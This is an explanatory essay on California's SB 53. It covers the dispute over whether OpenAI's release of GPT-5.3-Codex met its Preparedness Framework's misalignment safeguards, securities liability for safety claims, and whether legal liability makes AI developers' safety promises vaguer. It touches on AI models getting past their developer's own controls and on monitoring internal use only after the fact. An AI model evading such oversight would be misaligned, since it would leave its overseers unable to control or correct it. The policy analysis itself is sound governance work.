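In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

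The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires High-standard protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", without further conditions. The risks column describes how a model might get past OpenAI's own controls, and includes the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

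The Midas Project reads the safeguard as written, so any model that is High in cybersecurity needs the protection. OpenAI also applies the condition from the risk column to the safeguard, so only a High model with long-range autonomy needs it. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and it promised to clarify it.

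OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguard column is headed "risk-specific", and the condition is attached to the risk that misalignment safeguards most obviously address. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category. The cybersecurity row would add little if it had the same condition. Most readers would probably assume that a requirement printed without a condition has none. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

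OpenAI does not claim to have met the stricter requirement. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged in the system card that this would not be enough for a formal report on safeguards against such risks. It therefore complied only if its reading is right and the model lacked long-range autonomy.

OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. According to the system card, a US government team found the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in one outside set of multi-stage attacks.

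OpenAI also treated two similar doubts differently. It could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so as a precaution it treated the model as High. It had no robust way to measure the model's autonomy either, but it went without the extra safeguards that the same caution would have led it to add.

The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it applies only to statements, so it would not excuse an actual failure to comply. A court would have to decide what the table means. Courts often give an ambiguous contract the meaning less favourable to the party that wrote it. A safety framework isn't a contract, so a court might not apply that rule, though the rule would suit a document whose author wants the public to rely on it.

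No court has ruled on this. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release has become public. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of that incident in September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He has other leverage over OpenAI, including a binding security agreement the company signed when it restructured in 2025. SB 53 may therefore matter less in that case than older laws and an agreement he can enforce.

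The same allegation would be harder to bring today. Since May, OpenAI's framework under SB 53 has been the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not contain the disputed requirement. A release that violated the Preparedness Framework might therefore no longer count as a failure to follow the SB 53 framework. It is still illegal for OpenAI to mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk, so falsely claiming to have followed the Preparedness Framework could break the law.

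### What investors can sue over

Securities law can impose much larger costs. Anthropic made a securities filing in October 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public. Before such a sale in the United States, a company files a registration statement describing its business and risks. Once the statement takes effect, investors can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if it misstated an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

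This would apply to whatever Anthropic tells investors about safety in its registration statement. If a company sold $60 billion of shares and those shares lost a third of their value when a concealed safety failure came out, investors could claim up to about $20 billion, which is 20,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

The courts have also considered statements of opinion, such as "we believe the risk is very low". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a developer that told investors it believed its models were low-risk might have to disclose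 that it had hardly tested them.

Securities law exists to protect investors, though, so they have no claim over a safety failure that never affects the share price. The law also encourages companies to warn of every conceivable danger, because they are seldom liable for a risk they disclosed. Readers therefore learn as little from a warning that "our models may cause serious harm" as from a promise that they won't.

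The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, but SB 53 includes no such reward.

### Whether liability makes developers say less

The main objection to these laws is that a developer can reduce its liability by promising less. This applies even to an honest company. If it makes 20 precise promises and has an independent 2% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year, it has a 33% chance of breaking at least one. If it replaces them with 20 statements about what it "aims" to do, that chance falls almost to zero.

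Companies may also avoid finding out about problems. A deadline that runs from discovery puts no pressure on a developer that never searches its records. Anthropic found its break-ins only because it went looking, and a company worried about penalties might choose not to look. OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring by law would help. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, says Anthropic's former voluntary promise to pause had a similar effect, creating "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company gave in to that pressure.

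The clearest evidence for the objection is the separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to comply with the law. Gallagher describes Anthropic's, published shortly before SB 53 took effect, as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the document builds on practices it had followed for years. That may be true of the subjects it covers, but it doesn't explain why the company kept its firmer commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it did not offer for legal compliance.

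Other evidence is less clear. Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it had been loosening its policy since 2024 and gave reasons that had nothing to do with the law. It then published longer risk reports than before. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to restore the promise but praised its "continuous industry-leading transparency". OpenAI's legal framework is vaguer than its Preparedness Framework in places, but it defines catastrophe far more broadly. It counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

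So far, the effect therefore seems to be more on what companies promise than on how much they disclose. The fines are too small to explain even the effect on promises. In the example of 20 promises, the company would break an average of 0.4 a year, for an expected fine of at most $400,000 a year under SB 53. Companies probably care more about lawsuits, investigations and being called lawbreakers in the news. If so, raising the fines might deter more lies without making frameworks much vaguer, since companies that fear bad publicity already have a reason to be vague.

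Legislators can limit how vague developers can be by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including internal use, so a developer can't ignore internal use altogether. The EU's Code requires a justification as well as a description. If the law allows for it, an auditor can then report that a section is too vague to check.

Critics disagree about how much further the law should go. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards, and that leaving them open is arguably a strength of SB 53. Gallagher prefers the model of accounting, in which an independent body of experts writes the rules under a regulator's supervision. Ball's worry is reasonable, since Anthropic had to abandon a safety margin that nobody could measure. It is a reason for legislators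 not to choose the numbers themselves, but they could still require developers to choose some.

A law could require each developer to publish a test and a pass mark for every threshold, along with what the developer will do if a model crosses that threshold. It could let the developer change these for future models but not for one already in training. Some companies would choose lenient pass marks, as xAI did, but readers could see how lenient they were. The Attorney General could also prove a violation without first arguing about which column of a table a condition belongs to.
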